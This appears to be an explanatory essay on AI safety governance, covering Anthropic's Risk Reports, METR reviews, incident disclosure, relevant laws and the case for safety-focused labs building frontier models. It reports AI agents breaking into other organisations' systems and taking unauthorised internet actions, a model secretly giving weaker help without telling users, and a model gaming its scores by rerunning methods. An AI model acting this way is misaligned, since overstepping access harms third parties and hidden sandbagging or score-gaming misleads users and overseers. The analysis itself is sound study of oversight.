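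In 2023, Paul Christiano, who ran the research group from which METR later separated, argued that evaluators should publish their tests, their results and descriptions of what AI models did well and badly. He estimated that this would do 5 to 10 times as much good as it did harm by speeding up AI, but called this a wild guess.

Christiano thought developers who underestimate a model will guard it too lightly and may wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond mainly to what they believe AI can do. The people pushing hardest to improve AI already have a good sense of its abilities because they work with it every day, so publication mostly informs everyone else.

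Christiano doubted that faster progress in 2023 would do much harm. At that time, companies spent little on turning language models into agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. If early publicity brought more investment, companies would make the easy improvements sooner and have fewer left for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day in 2023 might slow it by half a day later. He also thought a day would be worth about twice as much later, when more people would be working on the dangers and could study the relevant systems, so the loss and the gain would cancel out.

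This part of his argument is weaker now, because companies invest heavily in agents and no longer leave easy improvements unmade. His point about informing outsiders has become more important. In 2023 outsiders could use most of the best models and judge for themselves, but by 2026 companies were keeping some of their strongest models for internal use.

A company can tell the public useful things about a system without publishing everything a rival would need to copy it, and neither Kokotajlo nor Christiano argued for publishing that much. Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2 is an example. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Publishing these scores warned the public that Anthropic's research may be about to speed up, without revealing to competitors how to train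 such a model. But the scores were already a month old when Anthropic published them, which thezvi considered quite a long time at the current pace.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, introduced Risk Reports when it took effect on 24 February. The same version dropped an earlier promise to pause if the company couldn't make its models safe enough, and the commitment to explain itself in Risk Reports partly replaces that promise.

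Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months covering all its public models and any internal model that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. For each kind of catastrophe, Anthropic must describe the evidence about what its models can do, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and state whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve it too.

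The policy names legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for removing material from the public version, and adds that there may be others. Intellectual property is a very broad ground, because almost any detail of how a company trains a model has commercial value. The table of contents of the first report, published in February, shows that Anthropic removed one whole appendix.

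Under version 3.0, staff with ordinary security clearance could read the complete report. An employee who thought the public version was misleading could report it anonymously, which gave Anthropic a check that didn't depend on outsiders. But employees can't show the public what is missing, and many of them own shares in the company.

Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year. A report is significantly redacted if outside researchers couldn't tell from the public version whether they agreed with its conclusions. A heavily redacted report on slightly weaker models therefore needs no review. A full report on a highly capable model doesn't need one either, although readers could judge that report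 for themselves.

The review would be fairly demanding. Reviewers could have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. They would see everything except what the company had to withhold for legal reasons, and they would publish their views on both the risks and the redactions. The weakness is that people within Anthropic's own governance system decide whether a report meets the two conditions for review.

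In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic would set its own goals, judge its own progress and choose its own redactions. They still thought the reports valuable, because a model can be dangerous before its release and no other frontier developer explained in a structured way why it had decided to go ahead.

Anthropic has changed the rules several times since. Version 3.2, in April, allowed the Trust to request an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). This is an improvement because the Trust can request one even if neither condition is met. By the time of the August report, the Trust had not used this power.

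Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction and try to give a brief reason for it. But Anthropic no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance. At least 200 employees must see it, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that the company was growing and that some information was too sensitive to share so widely. Conjecture's calculation about leaks supports that decision, but fewer people will be able to notice if the public version is misleading.

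The same version narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. Suppose AI tools would have doubled the rate of progress, but new ideas have become so much harder to find that models improve only as fast as before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of a rapid acceleration. Such an acceleration is worth watching for, but the threshold also determines when Anthropic must accept an outside review, so a company could rely on AI for most of its research without ever having to obtain one.

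### What outside reviewers have found

Anthropic asked for outside reviews before its rules required any. The first came in October 2025, when Anthropic gave METR the redacted and complete drafts of a trial report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's claim that this risk was very low but not negligible.

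In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR a revised version during the review, and METR published an assessment of each version and explained how they differed. Readers could therefore see that Anthropic had changed the text, which a single final document would not have shown.

METR was more critical of the first Risk Report. Anthropic had argued in February that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was criticising the argument, not claiming that the risk was high. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public report, and again published reviews of both the original and the revised text.

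These reviews show that a company can let an outsider criticise its reasoning in public without revealing its secrets. But they cover only parts of Anthropic's reports, and Anthropic did not have to invite them.

METR has tried the same approach with several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where noted, it had left out no company information that was important to its conclusions. Readers still can't see the missing material, but they know whether someone who has seen it thinks it matters, which is much more useful than a redaction with no explanation.

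The August Risk Report shows why such a statement is needed. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft report left out or misrepresented anything. The model took 24 minutes and found the draft largely faithful. But it objected that Anthropic had removed every detail of an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, and it suggested publishing a less specific account. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without that account.

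An AI model reviewing its own developer is hardly independent, but Anthropic published the model's criticisms, so readers know that the missing incident may be important. An outside reviewer with the same access could have told them how important it was.

### How long the public waited for bad news

A report published every few months is a reasonable way to share an estimate of risk but a slow way to disclose a failure. Anthropic began using its biological weapons filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned the filters off also stopped the system from recording suspicious requests for review.

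Anthropic had not considered these platforms when it wrote its February report. It later used a model to search the exchanges, and staff read the 62 most worrying ones that didn't come from its own teams or from deliberate safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse. In August Anthropic described the gap and revised its February estimate from very low to low. The February report was wrong because the company didn't know about the problem, and the correction came about four months after the gap had closed. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps. They could have started looking in April if Anthropic had disclosed this one then.

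Companies disclosed the break-ins of July 2026 much faster once they knew about them. The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's incidents happened during security tests of Claude models, when a contractor's test system gave the models internet access by mistake.

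| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | The earliest in April | After a search of test records began on 23 July | 30 July |

OpenAI took a week to connect the attack with its agents and about a day to disclose it. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for roughly three months, but the company told the public within a week of starting to look. Most of the delay came from failing to notice the incidents, so a law setting a disclosure deadline that runs from discovery would have made little difference. Keeping better records and having someone review them could have saved months.

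Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic might have found the incidents eventually, but the timing is good evidence that one company's disclosure can lead another to discover its own failures. The models of racing leave out this benefit because they deal only with news about capability.

A developer isn't always the first to report an incident involving its systems. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had also probed US government websites during the summer.

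A prompt announcement can still leave out much. In its letter, Casar's office complains that Anthropic was unwilling to give members of Congress the information they had requested. It asks the company to publish a detailed report with a complete timeline, the results of its follow-up experiments and all of METR's findings. Anthropic had said on 31 August that it was still analysing the incidents in depth. Some delay is reasonable for that work, if the company sets a date for finishing it.

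### What the law requires

Until recently, a developer could decide for itself whether to report any of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on it. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

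The law's definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model could break into another company's computers without meeting either condition. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the removals and keep the full text for five years.

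New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Mondaq reported in April that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it didn't apply to any of the incidents of 2026.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Its deadlines for a first report range from two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, companies should also use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

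The European rules mainly concern models that companies put on the market, so they may largely not cover a system that a developer uses only for its own research. California's law does cover internal use, but companies send the summaries to officials, and the public can't demand to see them. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly what companies already have to give the authorities in California and Europe. Anthropic goes further mainly by publishing this information, which these laws don't require its rivals to do.

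## Why safety-focused organisations build frontier models

A company that never trains a frontier model has no dangerous systems of its own to report on. Anthropic's founders thought AI could be catastrophic but decided to build it, as others had before them. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence Inc., which planned to make AI more powerful as fast as possible while keeping its safety work ahead.

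The argument for building has four premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not careful organisations take part.
2. Safety researchers need access to the strongest models.
3. A leading developer can influence its rivals and the law.
4. A careful leader is better than a careless one.

Anthropic argued at length in its 2023 essay on AI safety that safety research needs access to frontier models. It gives the rest of its reasoning more directly in Claude's constitution, where it calls its position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. The online commenter kouteiheika, who quoted this passage, was unimpressed and thought the greater danger was that rich and powerful people would keep the technology for themselves.

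Safe Superintelligence relied much less on influence. To avoid commercial pressure, it planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe system far more capable than people. That plan would also leave it with fewer customers and less public evidence to persuade others.

### Whether someone else would build it

If one leading company closed today, its rivals would probably soon reach the same level. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score for each model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on this index has changed hands 17 times since early 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January the best models that anyone can download had trailed the best closed models by four months on average.

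This is good evidence that no single company can prevent powerful AI by not building it, but much weaker evidence about when powerful AI would arrive. If a new competitor brings it forward by a year, safety researchers have one year less to work, even if someone would have built it eventually.

Companies also help make the premise true by acting on it. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders and Ilya Sutskever later left OpenAI and started their own companies. Each group had reasons to think it would be more careful than the existing developers, and each added a well-funded competitor. The next group of worried researchers could then cite the faster race as a reason to join it.

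*Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post defending the 2024 release of Claude 3 Opus, argues that an extra competitor could slow AI development. A company with the best product can charge high prices and attract most of the investment. If several companies have similar products, investors don't know which will win and expect lower profits, so they will probably invest less.

Competition between AI developers has not made investors' money scarce. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that by October 2026, Anthropic alone had signed contracts for computing power worth roughly $637 billion. A monopoly might have attracted even more money.

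### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic gave several reasons for wanting its own large models. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems about as capable as people. Some safety methods also need a capable model to work. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit a list of principles, and in debate, two models argue to help a person judge which is right. Researchers also have to learn how a method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that proving it would require working on large models.

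Outsiders can use a company's model over the internet, but Anthropic argued that researchers need the model itself to examine its internal workings or retrain it.

Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers is a useful test of this claim. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways of correcting ten faults in other models:

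- agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs
- giving in to jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in a document
- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting a flawed measure of success
- hiding uncertainty

Five copies of Claude worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes. It then saw the model's scores and tried again. The copies could read one another's results.

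A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If a model began at 40% on a test and reached 85%, the method had closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75%. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which made it hard to do well by mastering one test. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third would score zero, compared with 53% under an ordinary average.

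For each fault, the researchers also held back a test that Claude never saw. The top-scoring method beat the original model on all ten tests. The methods they chose for further testing also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. Claude's best method beat the best human one every time, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people received $150 an hour.

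However, the contest was uneven. Claude could revise its methods after seeing the results, while the people couldn't revise the ideas they submitted. Claude's result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Anthropic says it views the result "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence that Claude can find promising methods for people to refine.

Anthropic's most striking figures need the same careful reading. On deception, its chart shows Claude closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%. But the 20% is the average of six human proposals, and Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

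The methods also reduced models' ability to follow instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of around ten points. Claude tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

An outside group could have done most of this work. The small models were free to download, Opus 4.8 was available to paying customers, and Anthropic has since released the software that ran the experiment. Only one part needed access that outsiders lack. In it, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that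 Anthropic released. This is probably the most important part of the study, because it resembles a future in which AI systems help make their successors safe. But the researchers relied on automated tests of behaviour and did not check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

Outsiders who depend on a company's models are also subject to its rules. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weaker help with building frontier language models, without telling the user. A safety researcher whose work resembles frontier development could have drawn false conclusions as a result. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of use. After criticism, it told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible.

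Safety researchers need access to frontier models for some important work. That is a reason to give careful people access, which an existing developer can do without anyone founding another company. Anthropic would reply that existing companies may refuse, and that a safety method is useful only if an organisation knows how to put it into a real product quickly.

### Whether a careful developer changes its rivals

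Suppose three developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is about 14.3%. If a careful fourth developer joins with a risk of only 2%, the total rises to 16%, because the other three are still there. The newcomer makes the world safer only if it reduces the others' risk enough, in this case from 5% each to below about 4.4%. If its arrival made them hurry, it would also have to offset the risk this added.

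The case for building frontier models therefore depends heavily on influence. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published safety frameworks with a similar structure. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, points out that this doesn't prove the other companies were following Anthropic, since all three faced similar pressure from regulators. The British government, for instance, had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit that November. Dubach also expects rivals to become less willing to copy Anthropic as it competes with them for more customers.

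Altman's promise to admit independent evaluators, made on the same day as Amodei's, is better evidence. The Hugging Face attack had already put pressure on OpenAI, but a promise from a direct competitor was harder to ignore than one from a research group.

Anthropic's influence on AI law is mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, an AI safety bill, by removing the state's power to enforce it before any harm occurred. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed the narrower SB 53, which became law. Supporters can say Anthropic helped California get a workable law, while critics say it used its reputation for safety to resist a stronger one. Either way, politicians take a large developer's opinion seriously, and Anthropic has a financial interest in what they decide.

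### Whether a careful developer stays careful

In his notes, *Anthropic*, the software designer Matuschak found the company's 2023 essay unpersuasive, partly because it barely discussed incentives. He thought founders, investors and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster, and that Anthropic needed to explain why they would resist those incentives.

Those reasons have become much stronger. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a CNBC report that Anthropic brought in roughly $17 billion in the third quarter alone. That is about $68 billion a year, close to the $65 billion annual rate that Reuters reported for the end of July.

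Suppose that delaying a new model by three months would cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue for that quarter. The delay would have cost about $58 million in early 2025 and $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic also has to pay for computing contracts worth about 19 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The payments are spread over years, but its revenue has to keep growing to cover them.

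Revenue also pays for safety research, and a company with no money can't stay influential for long. Anthropic has accepted commercial losses for its principles. It refused to relax its limits on military use of Claude, which led to a contracting dispute with the US Department of Defense. According to Dubach, a federal judge issued a temporary injunction against the department in March 2026. Amodei has admitted that he finds it hard to balance safety with commercial pressure.

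The Pentagon dispute shows that Anthropic will give up some business, but not that it would give up its place at the frontier. That would be a far greater loss and, by Anthropic's own argument, would also reduce its power to do good.

### What Anthropic said about advancing the frontier

Some people believed Anthropic had promised to limit its effect on the race. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, says he discussed the company's plans with Amodei in October 2022. He came away believing that it would train very powerful models for research but release only "second-best" ones, after a competitor had released something as good. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly understood that Amodei had committed not to advance the frontier meaningfully with a release.

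Evan Hubinger, who had moved from MIRI to Anthropic, remembered a much looser strategy. Before he joined, he had understood that Anthropic would think carefully about when to release a model, and improve capabilities for the sake of safety research. Other employees have reportedly said that holding back was a general aim for a while, but never an explicit commitment.

Anthropic's public statements don't settle the dispute. The company wrote in its 2023 essay that it began releasing Claude once the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. This fits what Branwen and Moskovitz remembered, but the essay contains no promise to stay behind. It says that Anthropic must make every effort to avoid speeding up the release of dangerous technology, and also that careful researchers must not fall far behind the frontier.

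Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index in early 2024, after GPT-4 had led for roughly a year. Epoch AI notes that no model has led for as long since. Anthropic announced at the time that the Claude 3 models set new industry benchmarks. Some of its defenders argued that the improvement over the year-old GPT-4 was small.

Anthropic took the lead again with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Other companies' models then held the top of the index until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 161, one point more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani. Anthropic did not have a policy of releasing only second-best models, but it wasn't constantly ahead either. A one-point lead adds little to what customers can already do, though it may still encourage a rival to release its next model sooner.

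Nobody outside those conversations can tell whether Amodei made a promise, spoke loosely or changed his mind. If he did change his mind, Anthropic should have told the people who had invested or taken jobs on the earlier understanding. The dispute shows that a private assurance about the frontier is almost worthless as a safeguard, because nobody can check it or agree on what it meant.

### A standard to meet before building

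*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), which MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, describes what an organisation would need beyond good intentions before it could be trusted to build AGI.

The project would need trustworthy command, meaning that the people with legal and practical control of it deserve that control. Its leaders and staff would need a credible commitment to the common good. It would also need to meet four other requirements, which the table summarises at three of Yudkowsky's levels.

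| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to keep research secret | Staff can avoid publishing a risky idea, at some cost to themselves | A closed group keeps such ideas secret with the leaders' approval | Everyone accepts secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
| Security | Strangers can't wander into the building | Files are encrypted and an amateur couldn't steal them | A major government couldn't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
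| Understanding of alignment | Some leaders know that AI won't automatically do what they want | Leaders expect alignment to be fairly hard, and the safety team does sound work | A proven alignment expert directs the technical work, and everyone expects it to be extremely hard and dangerous |
| Resources | Enough money, staff and computing power to attract more | Able to reach a chosen goal a year or more before most of the field | Two years ahead of everyone else, with no obvious way for rivals to catch up |

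A project has to be adequate on all six dimensions, because strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent researchers but poor security may build a dangerous system that someone else steals. In 2017 MIRI believed that no project was adequate on all six.

No current developer appears to have adequate resources by Yudkowsky's standard, which calls for a two-year lead. The longest lead so far, GPT-4's, was about a year, and the next longest, held by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months. Anthropic may be further ahead than it appears from its public models, because it has kept some models for internal use. But free models are only four months behind the best public ones, so Anthropic's internal models would have to be far better than those public models to give it a two-year lead.

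This part of the standard is also hard to reconcile with wanting careful developers to avoid speeding up AI, because an organisation can hardly get two years ahead without advancing the frontier. Yudkowsky wanted the organisation to keep its discoveries secret, which would at least avoid helping its rivals, but a company that sells its models to thousands of businesses can only partly do this.

Anthropic does better on whether the people in control can be trusted, though outsiders can judge only the formal arrangements. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through one special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* reports that most of the shares strategic partners hold carry no votes. Ordinary investors therefore can't use their votes to make the company move faster.

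These arrangements protect the founders from investors but do little to restrain the founders on the public's behalf. Amodei owns or controls 245 million shares, and each of the other six founders has more than 200 million, so all seven gain if the company grows. The Trust could check them, but it hasn't yet had to do so in a public conflict.

Yudkowsky was concerned with practical control as well as votes. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, several of which build competing models. These suppliers can't choose its directors, but the company would struggle to operate without them. Control of Anthropic is probably better protected than control of an ordinary public company, but outsiders still couldn't confidently call its structure adequate.

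### Alternatives to building

A safety-focused organisation can remain a research or evaluation body instead of building frontier models. METR has influenced how Anthropic describes its risks without training a competing model, and METR doesn't lose sales when it reports bad news. Outside researchers can also use free models to do much of the work that Anthropic said in 2023 required models of its own. They can examine the internal workings of a model about four months behind the frontier and retrain it as they like.

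Outside researchers would still find some dangers late. Edwards and Emberson put the average gap at 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a fault that appears only in the newest models could affect many users before outsiders could study it fully. Outside bodies also depend on companies for access to unreleased models, unless a law gives them a right to it. Even so, a group that mainly wants to do safety research now has a weaker reason to become a frontier developer than Anthropic had in 2021.

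Another choice is to campaign for a halt, as MIRI has done since 2024. MIRI's earlier plan was much like Anthropic's. MIRI hoped that an adequate project would build a limited, well-understood AGI and use it to end the immediate danger from other projects. It abandoned that plan when its leaders lost hope of solving alignment in time.

Anthropic's 2023 essay also allows for a halt. Anthropic says that if alignment proves essentially impossible, its role will be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm", and that it should act as though alignment may be impossible until it has good evidence otherwise. But the essay doesn't specify what evidence would be enough for a halt, and a company that earns billions from AI will find it hard to decide that it has enough. In July 2025, Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology.

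If it did, governments would probably listen, because the company would be arguing against its own interests and could show them what its unreleased models had done. MIRI has less such evidence, but it can campaign now without risking income from AI products. The main weakness of its approach is that it needs several governments to agree, and they see AI as a source of wealth and military power. If they never agree, the campaign may have little effect on the companies beyond any public concern or regulation it has produced.

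In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed replacing frontier AI companies with one international project, a Multinational AGI Consortium. Member governments would ban everyone else from building the most advanced systems. The consortium could delay a model for a year without losing customers or being overtaken, and researchers from many countries could study it.

A single global project would have to be very well run, because there would be no second project to notice its mistakes. It would also give whoever controlled it extraordinary power, and a thief would need to break into only one place. Governments would have to trust one another enough to share the system and allow inspections of large data centres. Yudkowsky rated a global project of this sort, answerable to no one who would misuse it, as "unrealistic", a level beyond "excellent".

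## How to use a lead over less cautious developers

A careful developer that gets ahead of its rivals can use the time before they catch up to make its systems safer or to get further ahead. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described what a careful company should do in this position. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had tried some of the measures he proposed.

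### The Magma scenario

Karnofsky's imaginary company, Magma, has good reason to think that within a year it could build transformative AI, by which he means AI that could change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Magma also expects to have six months to two years before anyone else has much chance of deploying a comparable system.

Karnofsky also imagined a monitoring body, the International AI Agency, which could be anything from a private charity to an organisation set up by treaty. It would track the most advanced projects and try to stop dangerous ones. He expected its power to come mainly from its reputation. If it employed the best experts and argued its case well, governments would normally follow its advice. It might also have more direct influence through companies that rent out computing power, which could favour developers it approved of, and through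 chip makers, which could build in features that let outsiders monitor AI chips or switch them off.

In the first phase, nobody yet has a very powerful system that can be trusted. Magma works on alignment, protects its models from theft, seeks deals with other companies and produces safety work that everyone can use. It shares some dual-use findings only with careful developers. The agency watches the leading projects and spreads good practice.

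The second phase begins when Magma can be confident that some of its systems are very powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It then uses them to reduce the danger from everyone else, for example by having them do alignment research or find security flaws before attackers do. Karnofsky hoped that customers would prefer systems with a reputation for safety. Magma would then have more money and computing power, and could use its safe systems to help design better ones, so that careful developers stayed ahead.

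By the third phase, misaligned AI is no longer a serious worry, but there is still a serious risk that a government or a small group will use advanced technology to seize power, and several might try at once. Karnofsky wanted Magma to aim for a world in which the technology is safe and widely available and countries mostly go on governing themselves. He thought wider political reforms were a job for the whole world, not for an AI company.

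If these plans fail in either of the first two phases, the agency might urge governments to suppress dangerous AI projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military force. Karnofsky thought whoever approached the governments should already know them well, because a government that learns how powerful AI has become may decide to build it before its enemies do.

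He could also imagine Magma deploying a system that had a real chance of being catastrophically misaligned, because others were about to deploy something worse. He considered this a last resort and warned that any developer may be naturally biased towards thinking the world is better off if it goes first.

Karnofsky deliberately made the scenario easy. Magma and the agency are competent, want a good outcome and trust each other, and Magma has a longer lead than real companies can count on. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead speeds up the whole field, although he thinks it also gives Anthropic more influence over how careful its rivals are. A company in Magma's position would therefore have helped create some of the pressure it was trying to escape.

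### When waiting lowers the risk

Suppose Magma has a system ready, and deploying it now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Another six months of safety work would cut this to 4%, but a less careful rival, whose system carries a 20% risk, may deploy first. If *q* is the probability that the rival deploys first, the risk of waiting is 20*q* + 4(1 − *q*) per cent.

If *q* is 25%, waiting carries a risk of 8%, so Magma should wait. If *q* is 50%, the risk of waiting rises to 12%, and Magma should deploy now. The two choices are equally risky when *q* is 37.5%.

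This calculation assumes that Magma knows all the figures. It also assumes that the first system deployed either causes a catastrophe or protects the world from every later system, which is a lot to expect of a new AI system.

Suppose instead that both companies will deploy eventually and that neither system protects anyone from the other. If Magma deploys now, the risk of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. If it waits, the risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.8, or 23.2%. The order of deployment doesn't affect the risk, so Magma should wait whatever the value of *q*. Magma has a reason to hurry only if its system would make the rival's less dangerous, which is what Karnofsky hoped for in the second phase.

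The answer also depends heavily on how dangerous the rival is. The table uses the original assumptions again and shows the probability of the rival deploying first at which Magma should stop waiting.

| Risk from the rival's system | Magma should wait if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 75% |
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 40% | 17% |

Magma's managers have to guess these figures, and they will usually have commercial reasons to deploy. Suppose *q* is really 30% and the rival's risk is really 20%. Waiting then carries a risk of 8.8% and is the safer choice. But if the managers put *q* at 35% and the rival's risk at 25%, waiting appears to carry a risk of 11.4%, and they deploy. Both errors are small, and an outsider would struggle to prove that either was an error.

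A company may also be too confident in its own work. If Magma thinks its system is half as dangerous as it really is, it will put the risk at 5% now and 2% after six months, and will stop waiting once *q* reaches 17% instead of 37.5%. The rival may be doing the same calculation with Magma as the careless competitor, and if each company considers the other more dangerous, both will hurry.

Outside evaluators could make the estimates instead. They have less to gain from an early deployment, but they would need information about both Magma and its rival. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it must keep each company's secrets, which limits what it could tell the other.

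Magma can also wait for part of the six months, then look at the rival's progress and decide again. Suppose the first two months of work would cut Magma's risk from 10% to 6%, and the rival has only a 5% chance of deploying in that time. Waiting two months then carries a risk of 6.7%, much lower than the 10% from deploying now. This holds even if *q* over the full six months is 50% and waiting that long would be a mistake.

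### What a developer should have ready

Extra months are of little use to a developer that doesn't know what it has to finish. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, tries to list this work. He stresses that the views are his own and not promises by the company. He divides the future into three stages, according to whether AI can replace people in every remote job, including AI research.

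| Stage | What the best models can do | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | They can't yet replace remote workers | Alignment methods good enough for the first models that can; safeguards that work even against a model trying to do harm; security against all but the most capable governments; a plan for pausing |
| AI does much of the research | They can replace remote workers, mostly in ways people can follow | Security against the most advanced governments; alignment methods for systems far more capable than people; fast, largely automatic testing |
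| Life with superhuman AI | They are far better than people at most things | Institutions with democratic legitimacy that can take over the biggest decisions |

The last stage has no list of tasks, because Bowman thinks a developer that hasn't solved the main safety problems by then probably can't recover from a serious mistake. He also doubts that the safeguards for that stage will exist unless AI systems do a lot of safety research during the previous stage.

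Safety researchers may get much more done in a month of delay once AI systems can help them, so a developer that uses up its lead early may have none left when delay would help most. But the same systems can also speed up capabilities research, and the period in which they are useful but still fairly easy to control could be short. Bowman warns that this period may end abruptly.

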